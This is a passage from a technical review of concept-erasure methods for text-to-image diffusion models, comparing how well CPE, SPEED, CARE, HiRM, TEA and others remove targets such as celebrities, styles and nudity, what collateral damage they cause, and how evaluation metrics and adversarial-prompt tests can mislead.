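Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), who include the three developers of GLoCE, argue in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that editing only the key and value matrices cannot reliably protect a wide range of retained concepts. A weight change $\Delta W$ shifts a layer's key or value for a text embedding $e$ by $\Delta W e$, which is linear in $e$ whether $\Delta W$ comes from a formula or from training.

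Their first theorem connects these shifts to the layer's output. If the columns of $E$ are the token embeddings of a prompt, then

$$\|\text{change in output}\| \le \sum_h \left( C_1^h\,\|\Delta W_K^h E\| + C_2^h\,\|\Delta W_V^h E\| \right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads and the constants depend on the original weights and the size of the inputs. To change the output for a target prompt, an edit must make the right-hand side large. To guarantee that a retained prompt is safe, it must keep the right-hand side small.

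The second theorem concerns how small the shifts can be. Lee and colleagues model the embeddings of retained concepts as a mixture of clusters. Cluster $r$ contains a share $\pi_r$ of the embeddings, has its centre at $\mu_r$, and spreads out with variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For a single token, the average squared shift is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2 = \Big(\sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2\Big)\|\Delta W\|_F^2 + \sum_r \pi_r\,\|\Delta W \mu_r\|^2$$

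where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. (The published version covers a whole prompt and leaves out a factor in the first term, the number of tokens. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

An edit can make the second term zero by leaving every cluster centre in place, but the first term is zero only if $\Delta W = 0$. Lee and colleagues call this a dilemma because a larger weight change erases the target more strongly but also shifts the retained concepts more.

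### How far the argument goes

The first term is small when there is only one target embedding. The smallest weight change that shifts the output for target $t$ by a vector $b$ is $bt^\top/\|t\|^2$, and the sum of its squared entries is $\|b\|^2/\|t\|^2$. If $t$ is as long as a typical retained embedding, then in 768 dimensions $\|t\|^2$ is at least 768 times the average variance $\sum_r \pi_r\sigma_r^2$, so the first term is at most $\|b\|^2/768$. Its contribution to the root-mean-square shift of retained embeddings is at most 3.6% of the target's own shift.

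The term grows with the number of targets. If the target embeddings are at right angles to one another and all shifted by the same distance, the limit rises from 3.6% for one target to 36% for 100. The dilemma therefore explains little of the damage from erasing one celebrity, but it matters when erasing a hundred.

With one target, most of the damage must come from the second term, which is large when retained concepts overlap with the target, as the neighbour does in the worked example. This problem doesn't depend on any assumption about clusters, because if the target's embedding is a weighted sum of retained embeddings, a linear edit that leaves the outputs for all of those unchanged also leaves the target's output unchanged. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 768 linearly independent retained embeddings would rule out any exact solution, so a linear edit that has to protect a diverse enough set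 must erase the target incompletely or alter some retained concepts.

How bad the compromise is depends on the assumption that retained embeddings vary equally in every direction. If they vary little in some directions, an edit can use those directions with little effect on retained concepts. HOSE relies on such directions, and its results cast some doubt on the assumption of equal variation. Strict limits in every layer removed most nudity detections without worsening FID, but looser limits, which removed more, did worsen it. Useful directions therefore seem to exist, but there don't seem to be enough of them for thorough erasure.

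The first theorem also gives only an upper limit on the change in a layer's output. The actual change can be much smaller, for instance if the attention weights on the tokens whose values have shifted are small. Together, the two theorems establish that linear edits can't guarantee that retained concepts are preserved, but not how much an edited model's images will degrade. Lee and colleagues write only that such edits "may not" preserve retained concepts.

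### CPE's gate

A gate that opened only for target prompts would avoid the dilemma. Lee and colleagues concede that a perfect gate is infeasible, so CPE trains an approximate one, called the residual attention gate.

The gate has to consider several words at once. If the target is Bill Clinton, it should open for "Bill" in his name but not in "Bill Murray". With its causal attention, CLIP's text encoder can't make this distinction at the word "Bill" itself. The module therefore has its own small attention step. For a prompt of $m$ tokens, it computes

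$$T = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^\top (U_2E)}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}(v^\top E\,T)$$

Multiplying $E$ by $T$ mixes information between the tokens in both directions. The vector $g$ then gives each token a gate value between 0 and 1. The module adds the following to the layer's original keys or values $WE$:

$$R(E) = BA\,(E\,T)\,\text{diag}(g)$$

where $BA$ is a low-rank matrix, as in LoRA. All cross-attention layers share $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$, since whether a prompt mentions Bill Clinton doesn't depend on the layer.

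If the gate were always open and $T$ left every token unmixed, $R(E)$ would be an ordinary LoRA update and the argument against linear edits would apply to it. As with GLoCE, the gate keeps the module detachable. The module should at least need little compute, because the text embeddings stay the same throughout generation and the program can compute the new keys and values once per prompt.

### Training the gate

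The erasing loss compares keys and values directly, without running the U-Net. Let $E_t$ contain the embeddings of a target prompt and $E_a$ those of the matching anchor prompt. (Lee and colleagues call the anchor a "surrogate" and use "anchor" for retained concepts.) The loss is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,WE_t + R(E_t) - \left[WE_a - \eta\,W(E_t - E_a)\right]\big\|^2$$

At $\eta = 0$, the target receives the anchor's keys and values. A larger $\eta$ pushes the target's keys and values past the anchor's, further from the originals.

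This loss alone would not train the gate to close. The attention anchoring loss, $\mathbb{E}\,\|R(E_r)\|_F$, does so by penalising any output from the module for retained prompts $E_r$. A language model first lists many concepts of the same kind as the target, and training uses only the few most similar to the target. To keep the gate from memorising those few, the method adds noise to pairs of them and trains on random points in between.

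The gate also needs more protection against adversarial prompts than a linear edit does. A slight change to an embedding changes the effect of a linear edit only slightly, but it can switch a gate from open to closed. An attacker may therefore be able to close the gate while leaving the target's embedding almost intact. Lee and colleagues expect this kind of problem, since a nonlinear module trained on a limited number of target prompts may fail to cover the rest of the concept.

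Their search looks for such nudges. It learns several sets of vectors $E_{\text{adv}}$ to add to the target's embeddings, and adjusts each one to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,WE' + R(E') - WE_t\,\big\|_F, \qquad E' = E_t + E_{\text{adv}}$$

A small value means the gated model again produces almost the original keys and values for the target. The next round of training also applies the erasing loss to these altered embeddings, and keeps the anchoring loss to protect retained concepts. Unlike RECE's search, this search has no closed-form solution because the gate is nonlinear.

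Lee and colleagues erased celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content, and report that CPE preserved the remaining concepts better than earlier methods and resisted attack prompts. They also checked concepts outside the target's category. After erasing the actor Andrew Garfield, for example, they checked images of the cartoon character Minnie and the style of the artist Alberto Seveso, as well as images of another actor, Keanu Reeves. Like other changes to keys and values, CPE does not protect against a starting latent that already contains the concept.

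### Erasing several concepts at once

Both methods can combine separately trained modules. Receler averages its erasers' outputs, so if ten run together and nine correctly do nothing, the tenth acts at a tenth of its strength. Huang and colleagues demonstrate the combination only with example images, so it is unclear how many concepts it can handle.

For each token, CPE instead applies only the module with the highest gate value. The relevant correction keeps its full strength, and small unwanted outputs from the other modules don't add up. However, the gates must now distinguish between targets as well as detect them, because a token receives the wrong correction if the wrong gate has the highest value.

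## Damage to other concepts compared with earlier methods

Erasing a concept can cause four kinds of collateral damage, and a method that avoids one kind may still do badly on another.

Erasing a concept usually does the most damage to similar concepts. When Moon and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a banana, eight of ten images showed one. After Receler had erased Pikachu from the model, only one of ten did, apparently because bananas and Pikachu are both yellow.

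Edits also damage concepts that usually appear together with the target. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after they used STEREO to erase nudity, the model drew barely recognisable figures when prompted for a person.

Erasing concepts can also make images stop matching unrelated prompts. *SPEED* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) reports that erasing 100 celebrities with UCE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.5 to 13.5, which means the images had little to do with their captions.

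Image quality can decline even when the images still match their prompts. In one experiment in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the edit barely changed the CLIP score, from 26.6 to 26.5, but raised FID from 14.0 to 22.0.

### What the developers report

The table below shows results from tests by the developers of newer methods. The first percentage in each cell is how often a classifier or detector still recognised the erased concepts, and the second is how often it recognised the retained ones. All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the prompts and detectors differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

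| Who ran the test | Target | ESD | Concept Ablation | UCE | Newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE's developers | Ten object and animal classes, one at a time | ESD-x: 27 / 97; ESD-u: 18 / 87 | 98 / 99 | 14 / 98 | MACE: 8 / 97 |
| Receler's developers | The same classes, paraphrased prompts | 39 / 75 | – | – | Receler: 18 / 82 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 celebrities at once | – | 61 / 78 | 0 / 71 | MACE: 2 / 88; SPEED: 2 / 89 |
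| Li and colleagues | 100 celebrities at once | – | 43 / 59 | 0 / 21 | MACE: 5 / 80; SPEED: 6 / 86 |

For single objects, MACE erased the target more thoroughly than UCE but preserved the other classes no better. Both methods left those classes almost as recognisable as before, so there was little room for improvement. Concept Ablation barely erased anything in this test, so its high retention score is weak evidence that it can remove one class without damaging others.

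The difference between methods grows as more concepts are erased from one model. With UCE, the share of celebrities not targeted for erasure who were still recognised fell from 71% after 10 erasures to 32% after 50 and 21% after 100. With MACE, it fell from 88% to 84% and then 80%. The MACE paper had reported 85% after 100 erasures, so the second team came close to reproducing its result. MACE took 29 minutes to erase the 100 celebrities, compared with two seconds for UCE and five for SPEED.

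Wei and colleagues claim that HOSE reduces harmful content by 80%, which fits the drop from 560 to 116 NudeNet detections in their comparison of thresholds. They acknowledge some loss of image quality but say it is smaller than with other editing methods.

The two broader comparisons below include neither HOSE nor the two gated methods, GLoCE and CPE.

### Neighbours in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

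Moon and colleagues built the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark to compare seven methods under the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its 33 targets are ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten items of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each target.

To test neighbours, they took the 100 words from WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP scored as most similar to the target. Each edited model generated ten images per word from the prompt "a photo of" that word, and the score is the share of images that show what the word names. The table gives averages over all four categories and, separately, for intellectual property:

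| Method | Target appears, all | Neighbour appears, all | Target appears, intellectual property | Neighbour appears, intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 32.9% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 5.0% | 38.3% |

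Receler and MACE did less damage to neighbouring concepts than ESD but far more than UCE and Concept Ablation. For intellectual property, UCE kept many more neighbours than Receler and MACE, even though it removed the target about as thoroughly as Receler and slightly more thoroughly than MACE. Weaker erasure therefore doesn't explain UCE's better preservation in that category, though it could explain it in the overall averages, where UCE erased less.

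In these results, newer methods do not generally do less damage to other concepts. This is compatible with the celebrity tests because each model in the benchmark has only one concept removed, and MACE's separate low-rank edits and fusion step seem to help mainly when there are many targets.

For unsafe content, UCE preserved other concepts well because it barely suppressed the target, which still appeared in 60% of images, compared with 65% before. MACE reduced this to 34%, but it also reduced the share of images containing neighbours from 61% to 13%. On ordinary captions, MACE's score on ImageReward, which estimates how well people would say an image fits its caption, fell from 0.17 to −1.40.

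The benchmark also tests whether a model still generates the other objects in a prompt that mentions the erased target. A language model lists those objects, and a vision-language model checks the image for each one. Images from Receler contained 50% of them, the lowest share of the seven methods, and images from Concept Ablation contained 60%, the highest. The unedited model's images contained only 56%, possibly because it also had to fit the target into the picture.

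When Moon and colleagues averaged each method's rank over nine measures, UCE came first, Receler second and MACE sixth. This average favours methods that erase less aggressively, since five of the measures concern preservation or image quality and only three concern erasure. UCE, for example, came sixth at removing the target concept.

All these figures rely on automatic checks, which limit their precision. The vision-language model that detects characters and styles was correct on about 83% of labelled images. The neighbours CLIP identifies are also broad. Those for Pikachu include Mickey Mouse and a lemon.

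UnlearnCanvas is an earlier benchmark built around a dataset of stylised images. According to Moon and colleagues, it covers styles and objects with one prompt per concept, and measures concept removal, general image quality, resistance to attack and the computing resources required.

### Concepts that appear with the target

A list of similar words can miss concepts that merely share a picture with the target. Stars are not similar to Van Gogh, but they often appear in images that imitate him. Kim, Lee and colleagues call these co-occurring associated retained concepts, or CARE, and measure their survival with a CARE score. (The erasure method called CARE, described below, is unrelated.)

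The test uses one such concept for each of three targets: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for tench. The edited model generates images from prompts that contain the concept word, and CLIP compares each image with that word and 80 object labels from MS-COCO. The score is the share of images for which the concept word is the best match.

| Method | Person, after erasing nudity | Stars, after erasing Van Gogh | Freshwater, after erasing tench |
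|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Concept Ablation | – | 0.90 | – |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The worst results for "person" came from AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both search for adversarial inputs during training. Their harm had looked only moderate by FID. MACE preserved people when erasing nudity but almost completely removed stars when erasing Van Gogh.

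Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, uses images of the target concept to choose which words to protect. CLIP picks the words that best match those images, and a clustering step discards the words closest to the target, such as "naked", and those with no clear relation to it. Training then penalises changes to the model's predictions for the remaining words. To erase the target, ReCARE reuses STEREO's search for embeddings that bring the concept back. In Kim and colleagues' nudity test, a learned-embedding attack succeeded 11% of the time against ReCARE and 20% against STEREO.

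Without the clustering and pruning, the attack succeeded 27% of the time and the score for "person" was 0.88. So protecting words too close to the target can weaken both erasure and preservation.

The scores warrant caution because each target is tested with only one word, and ReCARE probably trains to preserve those words. The scores correlate well with human counts (0.905), but some values differ between tables in the paper, with UCE at 0.83 in one and 0.91 in another. The ranking of methods also changes under SigLIP, a different image-text model, contrary to the paper's claim. STEREO scores 0.28 and ESD 0.23 under SigLIP, but they score 0.11 and 0.89 under CLIP.

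### SPEED: leaving retained concepts exactly alone

UCE weighs erasure against preservation in one sum, so it generally accepts some error on both. SPEED instead rules out any change to the outputs for its retained concepts. Let the columns of $C_0$ be the retained text embeddings, and let $P$ project onto the directions at right angles to all of them, which together form the null space. Since $PC_0 = 0$, a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves every retained output as it was. With $C_1$ for the target embeddings and $C_*$ for their anchors, SPEED minimises

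$$\|(W + \Delta P)\,C_1 - W C_*\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

HOSE uses a similar projection, but SPEED keeps UCE's stricter erasure condition. The solution has rank at most the number of target embeddings.

As with any linear edit, a long and varied list of retained concepts leaves nowhere to edit. A developer can then count nearly unused directions as free, as HOSE does, but this gives up the exact guarantee. Li and colleagues make three changes to the list to avoid this:

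1. They first compute an edit that ignores preservation, and measure how far it moves the output for each retained concept. Only concepts that move more than average stay on the list.
2. They add variations of the remaining concepts by adding noise to the embeddings, only along directions that the weight matrix nearly ignores. The variations therefore keep roughly the same meaning for the layer.
3. They require exactly unchanged outputs for the start-of-text token, which begins every prompt, and for the empty prompt used in guidance.

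The table shows the results of erasing Van Gogh. The neighbour figure is the average FID for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. Both FIDs compare images from before and after the edit, so a lower value means less change.

| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, neighbours | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.8 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.2 | 70.8 | 18.4 |
| UCE | 28.1 | 44.5 | 19.6 |
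| MACE | 26.7 | 64.0 | 23.2 |
| RECE | 26.4 | 60.4 | 23.5 |
| Null space only | 27.2 | 50.4 | 26.3 |
| SPEED | 26.3 | 29.4 | 20.4 |

SPEED removed the most of Van Gogh's style and changed the other painters' styles least. Choosing what to protect mattered more to this result than the form of the constraint. Without the three refinements, the null-space constraint erased more than UCE but also changed the other painters' styles more. Filtering the list of concepts to protect helped most, lowering the FID for the other painters from 48.2 to 38.0, and adding variations lowered it further to 29.4.

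The advantage is smaller in other comparisons. When the target was Snoopy, SPEED's average FID for four other cartoon characters was 21.7, compared with 25.4 for UCE, and the two methods erased Snoopy about equally well. In Li and colleagues' table, UCE has a lower FID than SPEED for Monet when the target is Picasso, and for Picasso when the target is Monet. These are two exceptions to their claim that SPEED has the lowest FID for every neighbouring concept.

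### CARE: removing only what sets the target apart

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, ask which part of a concept an edit should remove. Their method, CARE (covariance-aware retained-subspace erasure), extends AdaVD, which edits cross-attention layers while the model runs. In these layers, AdaVD subtracts each value vector's component along the target concept's value vector $t$. But the vector for Bruce Lee, for example, also carries features common to all faces, and subtracting those damages images of other people.

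CARE replaces $t$ with a different direction:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts, normally six. The matrix in brackets is large along directions in which these vectors are large, so its inverse shrinks those parts of $t$. What remains is mostly what distinguishes the target. The program then changes each value vector $v$ to

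$$v' = v - g\,\frac{d \cdot v}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

where the gate $g$ opens when $v$ resembles $t$.

In the earlier worked example, the target's value vector is $(1, 0)$ and the only retained vector is its neighbour, $(0.8, 0.6)$. With the gate fully open, AdaVD removes the target completely but moves the neighbour by 0.8, while CARE with $\gamma = 0.2$ moves the neighbour by only 0.22 and the target by 0.76. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, CARE stops moving the neighbour, but the target keeps its component along the neighbour, which is 80% of its length.

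Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When erasing Bruce Lee, CARE lowered the CLIP score for his name from 30.8 to 18.4, while AdaVD lowered it to 20.7. The average FID for four other celebrities was 4.7 with CARE, 7.8 with AdaVD and 72.5 with MACE. The AdaVD and MACE figures come from the AdaVD paper, not from new runs.

In the tests, a small change in $\gamma$ had a large effect on erasure, although in theory it gives smooth control over the trade-off. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was still 30.0, so the erasure had failed. At $\gamma = 0.2$, it was 17.2. Using retained concepts closely related to the target gave weaker erasure than using unrelated people or objects, and also a worse FID for Tom Cruise, the retained celebrity in the test. A user therefore can't protect the concepts closest to the target just by adding them to the retained list.

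Some of CARE's figures also conflict. After it erased Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob was only 7.4, which suggests almost no change, but SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7. With AdaVD, the CLIP score barely changed. When CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob's CLIP score was 27.2, although a second erasure would be expected to do more damage. At least one of these measurements may be wrong.

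CARE adds less than 1% to AdaVD's generation time. Like other run-time edits, however, it is easy to remove.

### What FID can miss

Few ordinary captions mention a target's neighbours, so FID on these captions can be good even when images of the neighbours get worse. In the Van Gogh comparison above, Concept Ablation has the best FID on ordinary captions and the worst on other painters. In the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, MACE roughly halved the share of neighbours that the model could draw, even though its average FID over all 33 targets was 13.3, the best of the seven methods and almost equal to the unedited model's 13.2.

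An edited model can even achieve a better FID than the original. After MACE erased Van Gogh in Kim and colleagues' test, FID improved from 14.1 to 12.6, although the model had almost stopped drawing recognisable stars. The reference images in such tests are usually photographs, so an edit that makes pictures look more like photographs can lower FID even if it also removes unrelated concepts. CLIP score fell from 0.314 to 0.286, which gave some indication of the damage.

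The ranking changes when FID compares the edited model's images with the original model's images instead of with photographs. Moon and colleagues measured 3.2 for Concept Ablation, 3.4 for UCE and 4.6 for MACE, so MACE changed the images most, although it had the best score against photographs. This version of FID also counts harmless changes as damage. For example, an extra button on Mickey Mouse raises FID even though the picture still shows Mickey Mouse.

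### What NudeNet counts

Detection errors also distort the comparison. Xiang and colleagues attacked their nudity-erased model with UnlearnDiffAtk, and NudeNet flagged nudity in 36 of the 118 cases. They checked those 36 and found no recognisable nudity in any of them. The false alarms included blurred patches that resembled censorship, clothed people, men's bare chests, armour and puppets.

NudeNet's errors can penalise the methods that do least damage. It has more chances to falsely detect nudity when a model still generates people, but dressed or blurred, than when a model no longer generates people properly. In the test of co-occurring concepts, STEREO had a perfect score for suppressing nudity without an attack, but also the lowest score for "person". A low detection count is therefore hard to interpret without evidence that the model can still generate clothed people.

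The alternative check has problems too. It asks LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety, two questions and combines the answers with NudeNet's confidence. On 83 labelled images, it caught 15 of the 19 that showed nudity and raised no false alarms. Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds on those same images, so it probably does worse on new images.

The change of detector also happens to favour their method:

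| Model | Attack succeeds, by NudeNet | Attack succeeds, by the new check |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 40% |
| UCE | 79% | 8% |
| MACE | 82% | 8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23% | 1% |
| STEREO | 25% | 0% |
| VisualErase | 31% | 0% |

VisualErase is less robust than AdvUnlearn and STEREO when measured with NudeNet, but VisualErase and STEREO both score zero under the new check. The unedited model's score also drops under the new check. Some of that drop is intended, since the new check ignores underwear and male chests, but it may also have missed some nudity. The percentages also imply that the researchers used 118 prompts for VisualErase and 142 for most of the other edited models.

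Moon and colleagues cite a finding that only 2.8% of the images generated from I2P prompts have a NudeNet probability above 50%. Most of these prompts are therefore a weak test of whether an edit removes nudity.

### Layers, rank or training loss

MACE, UCE and ESD differ in their losses, the weights they change, the rank of the change and the concepts they protect, so comparing the complete methods can't show why one does less damage than another. Finding the cause requires an experiment that varies one of these factors and holds the others fixed.

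Xiang and colleagues did this for the type of layer and for the loss. VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures, such as an image in Van Gogh's style and a realistic version of the same scene. Let $z_t$ be the noisy latent of the first picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the clean latent of the second. The training target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

This is the noise prediction that would turn the noisy painting into the realistic scene. The loss applies it both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and a retention term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

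Using the same loss each time, they trained different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase Van Gogh. They tested each version with UnlearnDiffAtk and with TINA+, a text-free attack that searches for a starting latent that leads back to an image of the target.

| Weights trained | Millions of weights | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | TINA+ succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
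| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

The smallest edit damaged image quality the most. Kim, Cha and colleagues found the reverse with their paired training target, where training only cross-attention gave a much better FID than training everything else. The difference probably comes from the loss. VisualErase also has to work with an empty prompt, which gives the key and value matrices the same text embeddings whatever the picture contains. Their outputs are then the same for a Van Gogh and a photograph, so training may distort both. The best layers to edit therefore depend on the loss.

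The choice of loss mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. When all attention weights were trained with only the prompted half of the loss and no retention term, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time. Adding the empty-prompt half reduced this to zero but raised FID from 16.0 to 22.0. Adding the retention term then lowered FID to 14.7. This 7.3-point drop is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst choices of weights in the table.

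For nudity, Xiang and colleagues also restricted training to the 10% of weights outside cross-attention that had the largest gradients. FID was 15.5, compared with 16.7 when all of those weights could change. TINA+ succeeded once with the full set and never with the 10%. They did not try a random 10%, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

None of these experiments varies rank. Kim, Cha and colleagues did, but their starting matrices changed with it, and FID on ordinary captions doesn't measure damage to closely related concepts. Zarei and colleagues came closest to isolating how layer choice affects such concepts, but they worked on a transformer and did not run a control that edited other blocks. No study has separately measured how rank and the choice of cross-attention layers affect closely related concepts in the U-Net.

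## Text encoders and models without a U-Net

Most of the edits described so far change how the U-Net responds to a prompt. Diff-QuickFix and AdvUnlearn instead change the text encoder, so that the U-Net receives less of the concept from the prompt. Editing the encoder matters more for newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which have no U-Net and no separate cross-attention layers to edit.

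### The case for and against editing the encoder

Editing the encoder can take very little computation, because the training loss can compare text vectors without generating any images. A developer can also copy one edited encoder into several models, since FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both include the type of CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1 uses.

The effect of changing a key or value matrix is linear in the text embedding, so an edit to the target concept also affects concepts with similar embeddings. CPE adds a detachable gate to address this. The text encoder's layers are nonlinear, so an edit to their weights could in principle change the target concept without changing a similar one, and the developer can still save the edit as part of the model.

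The main objection, as with Diff-QuickFix, is that the denoiser (the U-Net or transformer that removes the noise) can still generate the concept, and anyone who has the weights can restore the public CLIP encoder. In models with several text encoders, the concept can also enter through an encoder the developer did not edit.

### How HiRM works

High-level representation misdirection (HiRM) was motivated by Diff-QuickFix's poor results on nudity. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested Diff-QuickFix on 931 I2P prompts. It reduced the share of images with nudity from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. They then tried pushing the first block's output towards random vectors whenever the prompt mentioned nudity. This reduced nudity to 0.75% but lowered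 the CLIP score to 0.187, so the images barely matched their captions.

Their explanation draws on earlier research which found that a text encoder's first layers produce a loose collection of features, and that only the last layers combine these into a coherent meaning. Distorting the early features therefore harms many concepts at once. HiRM still changes the weights of the first block, where causal tracing had located visual attributes, but it measures the result at the last block:

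1. Run a prompt that names the target through the encoder, and record the vector $h_t$ for each token $t$ at the last of the 12 blocks, just after the output matrix of its self-attention layer.
2. Choose a destination vector $u_t$ for each token.
3. Adjust the first block's weights to bring $h_t$ closer to the destination, leaving the other 11 blocks fixed.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the loss is

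$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - c\,u_t\|^2$$

where $c$ sets the length of the destination vector. HiRM-R uses random directions with $c = 500$. HiRM-S uses the vectors of an anchor prompt with $c = 1$, for example "An image in photo style" when erasing a style. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so HiRM-S subtracts a "nudity direction" from the target's own vectors. This direction is the difference between the vectors for matching prompts with and without nudity, such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

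Training does not use any concepts the model should retain. The text encoder's first block has about 7 million weights, less than 1% as many as the U-Net, but the change to those weights is not constrained to be low-rank.

In one experiment, Lee, Kim and Hwang always trained the first block and varied the layer at which they applied the loss:

| Where the loss applies | Images with nudity | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
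|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.8% | 31.0 |
| First block, MLP output | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Second block, attention output | 3.7% | 25.8 |
| Last block, attention output | 2.5% | 30.1 |
| Last block, MLP output | 13.1% | 30.0 |

Applying the loss late clearly protects ordinary images. But the distinction between early features and late meaning does not explain why the two outputs of the last block differ fivefold in how much nudity remains. The experiment also trains only the first block, so it doesn't show that this is the best block to change.

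### HiRM's results on styles, objects and nudity

For UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark of stylised images, Lee, Kim and Hwang used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark's images. "Erased" is the share of target images that a classifier no longer recognised, and "kept" is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind.

| Method | Styles: erased / kept | Objects: erased / kept |
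|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99% / 81% | 92% / 56% |
| UCE | 98% / 60% | 94% / 39% |
| MACE | 55% / 90% | 68% / 99% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96% / 94% | 94% / 98% |
| HiRM-R | 96% / 89% | 93% / 98% |
| HiRM-S | 96% / 93% | 96% / 98% |

Both encoder methods look much better than the U-Net edits here, but HiRM barely improves on Diff-QuickFix, which is simpler and needs no training. UCE's poor retention is surprising because it preserved neighbouring concepts better than the other methods in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. The ranking of methods evidently depends a good deal on the benchmark.

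HiRM's advantage is in erasing nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 19% of the time against HiRM-S, compared with 54% against Diff-QuickFix and 35% against UCE. HiRM-S and UCE both had a CLIP score of 0.306 on ordinary captions, down from 0.315 before editing. SalUn resisted the attack better, at 10%, but had a lower CLIP score of 0.293.

In another test of what the denoiser can still draw, the unedited model starts an image of the target and the edited model finishes it. For a set of objects, a classifier recognised the target in 9% of the images that HiRM-S finished, compared with 43% for UCE. So an untouched U-Net does not necessarily complete an erased object from a partial image. Perhaps the early latent contains only a rough layout, and the redirected text steers the remaining steps away from the object. This result is weak evidence about what happens if a user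 restores the original encoder, but Lee, Kim and Hwang intend HiRM for models that a provider or platform controls.

### Adding HiRM to a U-Net edit

Since HiRM changes only the encoder, a developer can combine it with an edited U-Net. Lee, Kim and Hwang paired a HiRM-S encoder that erased nudity with a SPEED U-Net that erased 50 celebrities. The combination still suppressed nudity, with attack success rates of about 2% or less on the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion adversarial prompts. The erased celebrities were also about as hard to recognise as with SPEED alone (3.6% compared with 3.5%).

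With both edits, a classifier recognised 79% of the retained celebrities, down from 88% with SPEED alone. That drop is larger than the "marginal compromise" the paper describes. Because each edit erased a different concept, the experiment shows that the two can coexist but not that they reinforce each other.

Combining several encoder edits is harder. When the researchers trained a separate LoRA for each of six styles and averaged the weight changes, 88% of target images were no longer recognisable, but accuracy on other styles fell to 66%.

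### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the whole text encoder except its token embeddings. It pairs each of 50 prompts describing nudity with five clothed versions. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's vector which kind of prompt it came from, while the encoder learns to prevent this. A second loss keeps the vectors of the clothed prompts close to their original values.

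The reasoning is that a frozen denoiser receives information about the prompt only through these vectors, so it could not treat the two kinds differently if no classifier could separate them. The guarantee is about averages over sets of prompts, so it doesn't cover an adversarial prompt that resembles neither kind.

Even so, TEA did well against three sets of adversarial prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 1%, about the same as with AdvUnlearn. TEA took about 5 seconds to train, while AdvUnlearn took many hours. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average attack success rate fell from 43% to 7%, and the CLIP score dropped from 32.3 to 31.1.

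An ablation on version 1.4 supports MACE's observation that surrounding words also carry the concept. When Farashah and colleagues applied the discriminator only to the words that describe nudity, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 1% to 28%. An encoder edit that redirects only the target's own tokens therefore leaves the concept reachable through the surrounding words.

### Text and image tokens in one attention layer

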